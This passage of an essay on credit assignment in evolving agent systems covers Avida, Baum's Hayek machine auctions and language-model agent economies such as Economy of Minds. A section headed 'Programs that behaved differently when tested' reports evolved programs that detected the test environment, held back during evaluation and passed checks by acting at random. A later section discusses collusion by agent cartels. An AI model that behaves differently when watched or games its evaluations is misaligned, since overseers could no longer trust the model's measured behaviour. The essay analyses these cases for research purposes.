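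Avida assigns merit to a whole program for its own computation, without distinguishing between the program's instructions. When a useful instruction helps a program reproduce, the program's other instructions are therefore copied too.

Suppose one program in a population of 3,600 has a harmful instruction that slows its copying by 3%. A mutation then gives the same program a useful instruction that doubles its speed. Much later, another mutation removes the harmful instruction from one of its descendants.

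| Program | Relative copying speed | Rounds for one copy to outnumber the previous type |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | |
| With the useful and harmful instructions | 1.94 | 13 |
| With the useful instruction only | 2.00 | 269 |

The useful instruction spreads about twenty times faster than the harmful one disappears. These figures leave out chance, which slows the removal further. If each birth replaces a random program, a single copy without the harmful instruction has only about a 3% chance of taking over the population, so the instruction usually has to be removed many times before such a copy succeeds. An instruction that does nothing may stay indefinitely, since it hardly slows a program's reproduction in Avida, where longer programs get proportionally more processor time.

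The sorting works because an instruction is copied only as part of its program. An instruction that slows its program therefore slows its own spread, whereas a rule in a classifier system can succeed while the rules around it do worse. The same reasoning applies when an experimenter scores a system of language-model agents as a whole.

### Whether Avida belongs on the list

When they list Avida, Baum and Durdanovic cite *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999). In that experiment, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues compared simple programs, selected only for fast copying, with complex ones that also earned rewards for mathematical operations. They introduced millions of mutations and found the complex programs more robust. This is good evidence that Avida evolves complexity, but the mutations tested the parts of programs, and the experiment didn't examine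 programs taking credit for one another's work.

In ordinary Avida experiments, programs can hardly earn rewards from other programs' work. Agent B in the shared-reward example earned 30 by being active when a reward arrived, but in Avida it would have to produce the correct 32-bit output itself.

Baum and Durdanovic have a better case on property rights, because no Avida program owns its cell. An offspring can overwrite a neighbour that computes more than it does, without any penalty to its parent. A program's success depends on how efficiently it copies itself as well as on its merit. A mutant that lost the ability to compute NAND but needed less than half as many instructions to copy itself would spread, and the population would compute less.

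Something like this happened in Cicala and colleagues' system. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that solved tasks, so fewer tasks were solved. The number recovered when more compact replicators evolved and left room for other code. Avida is less exposed to this problem because its rewards directly increase copying speed.

Avida therefore fits Baum and Durdanovic's description of a system without full property rights, but its best-known results are a weak example of inaccurate credit. Complexity evolved without any credit assignment within programs, but credit between programs was mostly accurate. Classifier systems, by contrast, had trouble assigning credit between agents.

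### When one program's work benefits another

Experimenters can also let Avida programs exploit each other. Ofria and Wilke describe a command that inserts a program's offspring into another program's memory, where it runs on the host's processor time. This kind of parasite slows its host directly, unlike a Tierra parasite, which only borrowed its host's code.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports an experiment with 50 populations of hosts alone and 50 of hosts with parasites. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same logic operations. An infecting parasite took 80% of its host's processor time. The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 populations that had them. The study concludes that coevolution promoted complex traits.

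The infection rule may explain this, since a host could escape by giving up common operations and performing ones that the parasites lacked, and parasites could then gain by evolving those too. This is the best support from Avida for Baum and Durdanovic's claim, because credit clearly went to the wrong program and complexity evolved anyway, but it came from a setting that most Avida experiments leave switched off.

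Other experiments studied altruism. Biologists have proposed that a gene for altruism could spread if it also produced a visible marker, such as a green beard, so that carriers could recognise and help one another. MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic* describes how Jeff Clune, Heather Goldsby and others gave Avida programs such markers. To the team's surprise, the programs did not evolve to use the markers to choose whom to help. A program that has the marker but gives little still receives help, so the marker is easy to exploit. Altruism of this kind increased stably only when any mutation that changed how much a program gave also changed its marker, which kept the marker accurate.

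Groups of programs can also divide work between them. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) found that some groups came from a single lineage and others from several, depending on the settings. In the mixed groups, cooperation lasted despite unequal rewards only because lineages with highly rewarded roles evolved to limit their reproduction, which let the less rewarded lineages survive alongside them.

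### Programs that behaved differently when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case in which Ofria's measurements went wrong. He wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand mutations, without them also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. He removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

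Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the real population.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those in the real population. Programs then evolved to perform the rewarded tasks at random, only some of the time. Suppose a task doubles a program's speed and the program performs it half the time. The program has a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, its unmutated descendants run about 1.5 times as fast on average without facing another test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the real population and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

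When Cicala and colleagues penalised programs for each step they took to solve a task, some programs also evolved code that distinguished the test from an ordinary interaction and did less work during the test. This saved running time, which the penalty rewarded, whereas Ofria's programs escaped a limit that he had meant to apply everywhere.

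## The Hayek machine: agents that buy the right to act

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum (1996) proposed a learning system in which everything of value has an owner. Avida programs, by contrast, don't own the cells they occupy. Baum named his system the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its agents are small programs that hold money and bid against one another for the right to act.

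To compare ecosystems, Miller and Drexler had earlier imagined one in a box, with an experimenter presenting problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish would solve a narrow set of problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, and the rewards would barely affect it. In the Hayek machine, the agents as a group can get richer only through rewards from the window.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic, his colleague at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, developed four versions of the machine, which differ mainly in the language of the agents' programs. Their 2000 paper describes the third, Hayek3, in the most detail.

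### One auction after another

Hayek3 works on a task through a series of auctions. Each one runs as follows:

1. Every agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the current world and estimates how much the resulting state is worth.
2. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction, which owned the world until then. The first winner in each attempt pays its bid out of the system.
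4. The winner carries out its actions on the real world and keeps any reward.
5. The next auction begins, and the owner receives whatever the next winner bids.

The payments resemble those in Holland's bucket brigade, but only one agent at a time can act or receive a reward. An agent's wealth only limits how high it can bid, whereas in a classifier system strength determines the bid.

Baum and Durdanovic give the bids from a solved puzzle that paid a reward of 13. They imply these profits, before tax and the creators' share:

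| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Agent 1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | Agent 1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | Agent 1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Agent 1198 | 13.85 | 13.00 | -0.85 |

The bids rise as the agents get closer to a solution, which is the pattern that a stable chain of payments needs. Agent 1198 overbid slightly at the end, but it made a profit on other puzzles. Together, the agents gained 6.25, which is the reward of 13 minus the first bid of 6.75. This holds for any sequence of winners. If winner $t$ bids $b_t$ and receives reward $r_t$, its profit is $r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t$, and the payments between agents cancel when we add up all the profits:

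$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - b_1$$

Here $b_{T+1}$ is zero, because nobody buys the world after the attempt ends.

An agent whose wealth passes a fixed threshold creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy starting capital from its own money, and afterwards takes a tenth of the copy's profit plus a small constant sum. Every agent pays a tiny tax on each instruction it executes, which penalises slow programs. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns the remaining money to its creator, so the creator loses only what that agent lost.

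A run begins with one handwritten agent, Seed, which never bids and only produces random programs. Agents need no money to create others at this stage, because starting capital is zero. When one of Seed's descendants first earns a reward, the system raises starting capital to the largest reward, so a new agent can afford any sensible bid.

### Why a newcomer has to help

Baum and Durdanovic rely on three conditions, which they take from another 1988 paper by Miller and Drexler:

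- Everything has an owner. The auction gives one agent the whole world, and only that agent can act on it, sell it or collect its reward.
- Trade is voluntary. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself.
- Agents conserve money when they trade, because what one pays, another receives.

Suppose the current agents would earn an average total reward of $V$ from some state of the world onward, and the best of them bids $V$ for it. A newcomer has to bid more than $V$ to take control, so it makes a profit only if its own reward and the next agent's bid add up to more than $V$. If the later agents make only profitable trades, none of them will bid more than it expects to receive, so all this money must ultimately come from the world. The newcomer can therefore profit on average only if the world pays more than $V$ after it acts, which means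 it has to raise the system's total income.

This makes credit assignment accurate if the agents are rational. In a 1998 abstract reprinted by Emergent Epistemology Salon, Baum compares his result to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics. That theorem gives conditions under which trade between self-interested people leaves no way to make one of them better off without making another worse off.

### The shared reward with an owner

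In the earlier example, agent B took half of each reward of 100, even though it cut agent A's success rate from 90% to 60%.

If agent A owns the world in the Hayek machine and control is worth 90 to it, agent B must bid more than 90, say 91, to take over. But B earns only 60 on average.

| | Equal split | B buys control for 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment from the task | 60 | 60 |
| A receives | 30 | 91 |
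| B receives, after paying | 30 | -31 |

The task still pays 30 less than A would have earned alone, but now B bears the loss instead of A. If B starts with 100, it gains 9 when it succeeds and loses 91 when it fails. It would need 11 successes in a row to survive its first failure, and the chance of that is less than 0.4%, even before subtracting the tax and its creator's share of the profit. If B never bids high enough to win, the tax on running its program gradually reduces its wealth below its starting capital.

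The rule for removing agents often removes good newcomers too. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time would raise the system's income by 5. If it also bid 91, it would make an average profit of 4 per purchase, but it would have a 43% chance of removal at its first failure. Selection would have to produce such an agent several times before one became established.

### Copying stacks of coloured blocks

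The main test was Blocks World, a long-standing problem in artificial intelligence research. This version has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template, and the other three together hold the same colours in a random arrangement. The system has to copy the template onto the second stack by moving one block at a time, and then declare that it has finished. It earns a reward of $n$ for correctly copying a template $n$ blocks high, and nothing otherwise. It is allowed about two and a half times as many moves as the best method Baum and Durdanovic knew how to write by hand.

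People find this easy, but a block can lie under many others, and there are only three stacks. Clearing the others away can take a long sequence of moves, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

Training started with one-block problems. The problems got larger when Hayek3 was solving more than 75% of recent ones at its current level and more than 30% at the next. After a few hundred thousand problems, it solved 100-block goals almost every time. The best run, which used three colours, solved almost 90% of 200-block goals. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, each making tens of moves, and the only reward came at the end. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz processor, but the trained system solved new 200-block problems in a few seconds.

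The population settled at 1,000 or more agents of three types. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the second stack, about 1,000 "stackers" each tried a different way to add correct ones, and "closers" declared the job finished. At the start of a problem, all the bids were low and a cleaner won. Once the wrong blocks were gone, the stacker that added the most correct blocks usually won each auction. When no stacker could improve the stack, a closer won.

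The strategy could fail if the next block lay under five or ten others and no agent could reach it. This happened more often with more colours, so runs with 10 or 20 colours needed up to 3,000 agents. These runs consistently solved problems of up to 50 blocks.

### What NumCorrect supplied, and how rivals did

The best results depended on an instruction called NumCorrect, which Baum and Durdanovic added to the language by hand. It counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy match the template. Nearly all the agents based their bids on it, with a formula that amounted to

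$$\text{bid} = A \times \text{NumCorrect} + B$$

where $A$ and $B$ were roughly constant for each agent. Cleaners had a positive $B$, so they won when little was correct. Hayek3 had to discover useful sequences of moves and learn to bid according to NumCorrect, but it got the measure of progress for free.

Without NumCorrect, Hayek3 evolved an approximation to it and solved problems of about 50 blocks. It found the exact expression only when the language also included an instruction that chooses between two pieces of code at random. A mutation could later make the better choice permanent, so evolution no longer had to find the whole expression all at once. But the evolved version was about 100 times slower than the built-in one, and after a week these runs had reached only 20-block problems.

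| System | Blocks in the goal |
|---|---|
| Hayek3 with NumCorrect | 100 almost always, 200 nearly 90% of the time in the best run |
| Hayek3 without NumCorrect | About 50 |
| Hayek3 without NumCorrect, with the random-choice instruction | 20 consistently, after a week |
| Neural network with NumCorrect | About 8, after which learning became unstable |
| Neural network without NumCorrect | 4 |
| Genetic programming | 3 in 70% of cases, 4 in 30% |
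| Hill climbing on machine-like code | About 4 |

Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs and scores each one as a unit, is the fairest comparison because it used the same language as Hayek3. The neural network was given an easier version of the task, in which it didn't have to recognise that it had finished. But it was also at a disadvantage, because it was given only the top five blocks of each stack and evaluated progress after every move.

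Baum and Durdanovic ran most of these comparisons themselves, with methods from the 1990s. They also mention a planning program by Jana Koehler that solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes. Koehler's program searched for a solution to one problem at a time, whereas Hayek3 learned to solve a whole class of problems. The 100-block problem also started with all its blocks unstacked on the table. Still, the claim that rival methods managed at most eight blocks applies only to learning methods on this version of the problem.

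The agents' language mattered a great deal. Hayek1 could solve large problems only if it also got rewards for partial progress. Hayek2 used machine code modelled on Tierra's. In *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies*, Baum and Durdanovic (1998) reported that Hayek2 did better on Blocks World than their hill climber and genetic program. Two years later, however, they called its language ineffective and impossible for people to understand.

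Hayek4 used rules written in a language that matches and rewrites patterns and can express any computation. It found five kinds of rule that together solve Blocks World problems of any size. This result is stronger than the 200-block runs, but it proved hard to reproduce.

### Half a cube and fifteen puzzles

On Rubik's cube, Baum and Durdanovic tried several languages, ways of presenting the cube and kinds of reward. When the reward was the number of small cubes placed correctly in a fixed order, Hayek3 learned to place about ten of them, the first layer and two more. They describe this as unscrambling about half a cube and note that many people don't get that far.

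In another run, Hayek3 was rewarded only for a complete solution, and the scrambles gradually got longer. It solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. These figures are hard to interpret because, in one of the two cube models, two of the three moves only turned the whole cube without scrambling it.

Rush Hour is a commercial puzzle with 40 problems, in which the player slides cars forwards and backwards on a six-by-six grid to free one marked car. Hayek3 trained on versions with some cars removed, and the system put more back as it improved. By the end, a typical run solved about five of the original problems, and the best run solved nine. All the runs together solved 15 different ones. Two to five agents usually worked on each solution.

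Baum and Durdanovic measured a problem's difficulty by how many moves a random search needed to solve it. The hardest problem that Hayek3 solved took the random search about 71,000 moves, while Hayek3 was limited to about 800. The 15 problems it solved included none of the ten hardest. Genetic programming with the same instructions never fully solved any of the 40 problems, even when it trained on just one.

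### Breaking the rules on purpose

A good language and a week of computing might have been enough to produce these results without property rights or conservation of money. Baum and Durdanovic therefore also ran versions of the system that broke these rules.

One version changed only how the auction picked its winner. It drew an agent at random, with probability proportional to the agent's bid, much as ZCS does with its groups of rules. This version never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on the cube.

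Baum and Durdanovic count this as a violation of property rights, because an owner can no longer refuse to sell. In the shared-reward example, suppose that A bids 90 to keep control and B bids 30. B would always lose the ordinary auction, but here it wins one draw in four. Each time it wins, B pays 30 for control and earns 60 on average, so it makes an average profit of 30. Meanwhile, the system's average income drops from 90 to 82.5.

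However, a random draw also does damage unrelated to who profits. Suppose ten of 1,000 agents are closers, and all 1,000 bid about the same amount. Each draw has a 1% chance of picking a closer, which ends the attempt. Over 100 auctions, the chance of stopping too early is 63%. Even a population with perfectly accurate credit would fail on tall stacks if a lottery decided who acted. The experiment shows that Hayek3 needs to let the highest bidder win, but it doesn't show how much of the collapse came from bad credit assignment. It would have helped to train a population with random draws and then test it with the highest bidder always winning.

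The runs in which agents could create money are more direct evidence about credit, because the highest bidder could still win. In some of these runs, new agents got their starting money from outside the system instead of from their creators. In others, bugs in the code let agents create money. Every time, the agents quickly evolved to exploit the free money and stopped cooperating to solve problems.

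The subsidy probably led selection to favour agents that sell to newcomers over agents that move blocks. Suppose each new agent starts with 100 units of money from outside the system. New agents often badly misjudge what a state is worth, so some bid all 100 for a world in which no block is in place. An owner that does nothing and waits for such a buyer earns as much as the reward for copying a 100-block stack.

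If a creator supplies the 100, an owner can still profit from a foolish buyer, but the creator loses what the owner gains. Creators that keep producing foolish buyers run out of money and stop breeding. An outside subsidy removes that limit because no agent bears the loss. Eurisko's H59 could similarly raise its own score without lowering any other.

Money could also leave the system too quickly. Baum and Durdanovic tried several levels of the tax on instructions, and above about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, the economy collapsed and left essentially random agents. Even a tax this small adds up because agents execute so many instructions. If 1,000 agents each execute 100 instructions in every auction, an attempt that lasts 100 auctions uses ten million instructions. A tax of a millionth of a unit per instruction would take 10 units. A tax of a hundred-thousandth would take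 100, the whole reward for a 100-block stack, so useful agents would go broke along with useless ones.

By contrast, Hayek3 tolerated changes that kept its basic rules. Varying the creators' share of profits from zero to a quarter had little effect. This makes it less likely that the system worked only because of careful tuning.

The evidence has gaps. A run took a day or more, results varied a lot between runs, and the reports of created money give no scores, only descriptions. The drop from 100 blocks to six is too large to be luck. The other failures are plausible and fit the theory, but we mostly have to take the descriptions on trust.

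None of these runs tested a system that conserved money but let agents take it from one another. Kwee and colleagues say that in one of Schmidhuber's systems from 1987, the first to enforce conservation, an agent could steal money and use it for a while without helping the system. Conservation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that money goes to the agents that earned it.

### Agents that start out irrational

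The argument that newcomers must help assumes rational agents, but Hayek3 starts with random programs. In his 1998 abstract, Baum presents the result for rational agents as established, and only conjectures that a population of ignorant agents can evolve until the result applies.

There is a reasonable case for the conjecture. An agent that pays too much for the right to act loses money to the seller, and the system removes the buyer. After training on Rush Hour, the last bid was usually a good estimate of the reward. But the agents also benefited from starting with problems so easy that random programs could solve some of them. A random program would practically never copy a 100-block stack, so a run that began with such stacks might never have brought any money into the economy.

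New agents also keep doing damage after the economy has settled. Baum and Durdanovic found that the average reward during training was lower than the trained agents could achieve, because newcomers kept arriving and often caused failures before they went broke. Pausing the creation of agents restored the higher reward.

Slightly harmful newcomers can also take over, because surviving agents must bid a little less than control is worth to them. If every agent bid exactly what it was going to receive, none would make a profit, and even a tiny tax would eventually remove them all. Suppose control is worth 90 to agent A, but A bids only 85. A newcomer that can earn 88 takes over by bidding 86. It makes a profit of 2 and reduces the system's income by 2.

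A profitable newcomer can't lower the system's income by more than the gap between the price and the true value. The gap here is 5, and competition should keep it small, since a mutant of A that bids 87 would outbid both A and the newcomer. So credit assignment in the Hayek machine is probably close to accurate.

### One owner, and a simulator

Auctioning the whole world makes it clear which agent should get each reward, but only one agent can act at a time, whereas Holland's rules could act in parallel. That is fine for a puzzle in which one move follows another. In a task that needs several agents to act together, someone would have to divide the world into separate pieces of property, and the success on Blocks World doesn't show how to do this. Baum and Durdanovic also wanted agents to buy and sell information, but hadn't found a way to make this work.

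Hayek3 also needs a simulator. Every agent tries out its actions on a copy of the world before it bids, so an auction among 1,000 agents is a search through 1,000 possible next steps. This is easy with simulated blocks, but a robot can't try 1,000 sequences of movements and undo all but the best. Part of Hayek3's success surely comes from this search, but looking ahead wasn't enough on its own. Baum and Durdanovic tested a system that tried every single move and chose the one with the best evolved estimate, and it solved only problems with fewer than ten blocks. Hayek3's agents made several moves at a time, so it was much easier to tell whether they had made progress.

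### Why progress on the cube stopped

In every version of the cube experiment, Hayek3 improved for a few days and then stopped. As more of the cube becomes correct, improving it further without undoing earlier work takes a longer sequence of moves. A longer sequence needs longer code, and half of that code is usually no more useful than none. Hayek4 got stuck on the cube for the same reason, even though its language could express any computation.

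Accurate credit didn't help on the cube. It lets the system keep a useful agent, but mutation has to find that agent first. In Avida, rewards for simpler operations preserved code that was useful for harder ones. The cube seems to have had no such intermediate steps.

One possible remedy was to reward agents for creating good agents, which Baum and Durdanovic call metalearning. In these runs, some agents never bid and only created others. They could take a random agent and replace a certain pattern in its code with something else. They received a share of their creations' profits, and part of that share went to the creators of any code they had reused, as a form of intellectual property. A creator of profitable agents could therefore afford to create more.

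Baum and Durdanovic tested whether creators learned anything useful by comparing them with a control in which creators did the same work, but the system replaced each new agent with a random mutant. After a week on Blocks World, the version with real creators did 30% to 50% better, so the creators had learned something. But matching patterns took so much computing time that the whole system did no better than the simpler one without creators. Creators also didn't get the cube experiments past the point where they stalled.

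### An attempt to rebuild Hayek4

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4 from its description and found it rather difficult to reproduce. They had to tune several settings and wrote that making the system stable "still seems to remain an art". Unlike the original, their version allowed one rule per agent instead of several, paid a fixed reward of 100 whatever the size of the problem, and used an extra method to adjust bids faster.

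When the five universal rules were entered by hand, the system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 blocks within 1,000. Progress became much slower when agents were allowed to create offspring without any mutation. In this version, new agents always bid slightly more than the highest bidder, so they always won, and probably disrupted a solution that already worked. When the system had to find the rules itself, it typically got no further than stacks of five blocks.

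This weakens the evidence for Hayek4 considerably. The changes to the design might explain the failure, but a method that works only with exactly the right settings is less useful than it appeared from the original reports. The failure shows that good rules for trade are not sufficient, but it doesn't refute the argument about property rights, since the rebuilt system largely kept those rules.

The team had more success with a problem that requires memory. A simulated animal starts on the left or right of a small maze, with food in the middle. It sees only the four neighbouring cells. One cell on the left path looks exactly like one on the right path, but the animal must go east from the first and west from the second. Without memory, no fixed set of rules can choose correctly in both cells.

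Kwee and colleagues gave the agents one bit of memory, which they could read and change. After about 1,000 attempts, the system had learned to set the bit to 0 on the left path and 1 on the right before it reached the confusing cells. By then the population, which had grown to 1,000 or more agents, had shrunk to eight. Some of these only set the bit, and they were paid because the next agent would buy a world with the bit set correctly. All the bids had settled at 100, the size of the reward. The maze was tiny, but the result shows that the payments can give agents credit for remembering something as well as for moving.

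### A proof, and what it needs

For a long time nobody had proved that bidding schemes like these lead the agents to the best overall behaviour. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved it for a modified auction, which addresses the gap between price and value that had let harmful newcomers in.

In the Hayek machine, the winner pays its own bid, so it gains by bidding as little as it can get away with. Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose that control is worth 90 to A and the best rival bid is 60. A pays 60 whether it bids 70 or 90, so it gains nothing by bidding less than 90, and risks losing control if a rival bids more than expected. The profit of winner $i$ at time $t$ is

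$$U_t^i = r_t + \gamma \max_k b_{t+1}^k - \max_{j \neq i} b_t^j$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later payments count for less. The last term is the price, the highest bid by any other agent.

This creates a new problem, because the previous owner receives the highest bid while the winner pays only the second-highest. If A bids 90 and pays 60, the previous owner receives 30 more than A paid. A could bid 900 and still pay 60, and agents would then compete to produce a state that isn't worth nearly that much. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They solve it by including at least two copies of every agent. Two identical agents value control equally, so at the equilibrium their bids match and the second-highest bid equals the highest. The winner then pays exactly what the previous owner receives.

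With these copies, the agents are in equilibrium when each bids the total reward that would follow if it acted now and the best agents acted afterwards. The highest bidder is then always the best choice.

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on a row of cells with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. One type of agent moved right and another moved left. Three results stand out for the question of conserving money:

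| Payment rule | Copies of each agent? | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| The winner pays its own bid | No | To bid almost nothing |
| The previous owner receives more than the winner pays | Yes or no | To bid more for moving left than right, the wrong way |
| Both amounts equal the second-highest bid | Yes | To bid close to the true values |

The bids in the second row, measured in a very simple task, support Baum and Durdanovic's account of what happens when agents can create money. The version in the last row also learned the task fastest. In a harder test, a group of these agents learned to rotate and shift images of handwritten digits until a separate program could recognise them, and succeeded about 93% of the time.

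The proof describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that agents will reach it. Chang and colleagues give an example with two agents, where control is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid, so the worse agent keeps control. Copies of the agents make this less likely because they add competition. The agents in the paper's experiments also didn't evolve. Their actions were fixed in advance, and each agent used a neural network to learn only how much to bid. The proof therefore covers how to pay a given set of agents, but not the problem that stalled the cube experiments, which was that the right agents never appeared.

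Researchers have continued to develop auctions of this kind. The LessWrong post *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* counts BRIA, a method by Caspar Oesterheld, among the more recent ones. Qi and colleagues used Baum's design with language models as the agents.

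## Language-model agents that bid, pay and are selected

Hayek3 stopped improving on Rubik's cube because random mutation never produced the agents required for further progress. A language model can write a plausible new agent in one attempt, since the agent can be a paragraph of instructions. Qi and colleagues used this in Economy of Minds, a population of language-model agents that compete in an auction like Baum's.

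All the agents in a population share one language model, whose parameters stay fixed. They differ in their prompts, the written instructions the model receives. Each agent has a bid, some money and two prompts, one for deciding when to act and one for acting.

### An auction among prompts

At every step, the model answers yes or no to each agent's first prompt, given the state of the task. Agents that get a yes enter the auction, and the highest bidder acts. As in the Hayek machine, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The last agent to act collects the reward.

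Hayek3's agents worked out their bids by trying their actions on a copy of the world. Economy of Minds has no such copy. A new agent gets its bid the first time it is eligible, from the formula

$$b_{\text{new}} = \max_a b_a + \varepsilon$$

where the maximum covers the other eligible agents and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The bid then stays fixed for the agent's whole life. This guarantees that a newcomer wins at least one auction, so the system tests it at least once. The similar rule in Kwee and colleagues' rebuilt Hayek4 probably did harm, but it may do less here because a prompt edited by a language model usually still makes sense, whereas a randomly mutated program often doesn't.

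Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes any that run out of money. The model creates new agents in two ways. In exploitation, it makes small changes to the richest agent's prompts. In exploration, it amends the prompts of a bankrupt or very poor agent to correct what went wrong. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the other agents' money to what it was before the task, and reruns the task.

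Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid ends up at or slightly below what control is worth. As in the Hayek machine, agents that bid too much go broke, and good newcomers outbid those that bid too little.

The proof assumes that good newcomers keep arriving, which did not happen on the cube. It also counts only the income an agent earns in one recurring situation. An agent that earns enough elsewhere can keep overpaying in that situation, as Grefenstette's rule R6 did.

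### Where the payments can go wrong

A fixed bid can pay for bad work as readily as for good work. Suppose a finisher bids 10 to write up the answer, and a correct answer pays 30. A careful executor, which does the calculation before it, bids 6 and gets the calculation right 80% of the time. Then a careless newcomer, right only 20% of the time, enters at 6.1 and takes over. If the finisher can't tell good calculations from bad ones, the averages are as follows:

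| | Careful executor | Careless executor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 24 | 6 |
| Executor's profit | 4 | 3.9 |
| Finisher's profit | 14 | -4 |

The careless executor makes almost as much as the careful one, while the finisher loses money on the careless executor's mistakes and eventually goes broke. A finisher that woke up only when the calculation looked right would avoid most of this loss, and the careless executor would usually go unpaid. How accurately credit is assigned therefore depends on how well the language model recognises bad work. In Hayek3, an agent's bid could also vary with the state of the world.

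In Economy of Minds, the money for new agents apparently comes from outside the economy, since nothing in the published algorithm deducts it from the parent. In the Hayek machine, creators funded their offspring, and cooperation collapsed when the money came from outside. The damage is probably smaller in Economy of Minds, because a newcomer bids only slightly more than its rivals and can't spend all its money on one purchase. But Baum and Durdanovic considered it essential that creators fund their offspring, and Qi and colleagues report no test of dropping that rule.

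They do consider collusion. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel goes broke if it loses money to outsiders. If it at least breaks even, it can survive and may become a monopoly. Eurisko's heuristics had no such limit on mutual rewards, because they could raise one another's scores without giving up any of their own.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested more directly whether an agent's wealth reflects its contribution. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet on a hidden state of the world, and those that bet on the true state split the pool. In one market, three agents observed the same bit through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. In theory, the ratio of the best-informed agent's wealth to that of the next best should multiply by about 1.4 each round, or by about 440,000 over 40 rounds.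 The best-informed agent did end up with nearly all the money. But two agents with identical information finished with unequal wealth, so selection by wealth could discard one of two equally good agents. The agents only made forecasts and didn't build on one another's work, so the experiment didn't test whether payments reach the right agent in a chain.

### Weak agents against a single complete one

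Qi and colleagues restricted their agents. For competition mathematics, the planners, executors and verifiers could write only about 128 tokens at a time. In financial research, each agent had only one of four tools. The main comparison was with a single agent that used the same language model without these restrictions.

| Test | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% best, 43.9% mean | 51.9%, single agent |
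| Mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | 44.3%, single agent |
| Financial research | 60% | 50%, debating agents; 45%, single agent |
| Scientific research | 20% best, 8.5% mean | 5% best, 1.8% mean, GEA |
| Chip design, energy times delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent; 80.2, DOSA |
| Data routing, cost (lower is better) | 657 best, 673 mean | 930, OpenEvolve |

GEA is a system of unrestricted agents that share experience and evolve. DOSA is a search method for chip design that doesn't use language models.

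The main result in mathematics is weaker than it looks. The best run with Llama beat the single agent, but the mean was eight points below it, and the team took the single agent's score from published work instead of measuring it. The financial test had only 20 questions, so 60% against 45% means twelve correct answers against nine. The science test also had 20 questions, and the best score was four correct answers against one. In chip design, most of the improvement over DOSA came from using a language model at all, and the economy reduced the remaining figure by another 9%.

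The population kept its specialists when the team added an unrestricted agent to the financial economy. This generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh task, then fell back to one agent, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the generalist's prompt, which filled with general cautions while the specialists' prompts became more precise about their tools.

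### What the ablations removed

An ablation removes or changes part of a system to see how much it matters. On the financial questions, the results were:

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points on average, less than one question out of 20. Removing exploration, in which a language model rewrites a failed agent, lowered it by 26.5 points and left the population far below the 45% it scored before training. Exploration was therefore the most valuable part. Some of the 26.5-point drop may have another cause, because a population that can't replace a bankrupt specialist may be left without one of its tools.

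The version without the auction can't be compared with the Hayek3 run that drew winners at random, because it is unclear what replaced the auction. On the mathematics problems, the team also varied the amounts of money, but not who paid whom. They tried multiplying the rent by ten, cutting the reward to a fifth and quadrupling the reward. Mean scores fell from 43.9% to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

The team also tried bids written by the language model, one constant bid for everyone, and bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's system. They say the fixed rule for newcomers worked best, but give no scores. None of these runs lets agents create money, take it from others or keep another agent's reward, so Economy of Minds adds little to Baum and Durdanovic's evidence that cooperation is destroyed when agents can do these things.

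### Scoring only the finished program

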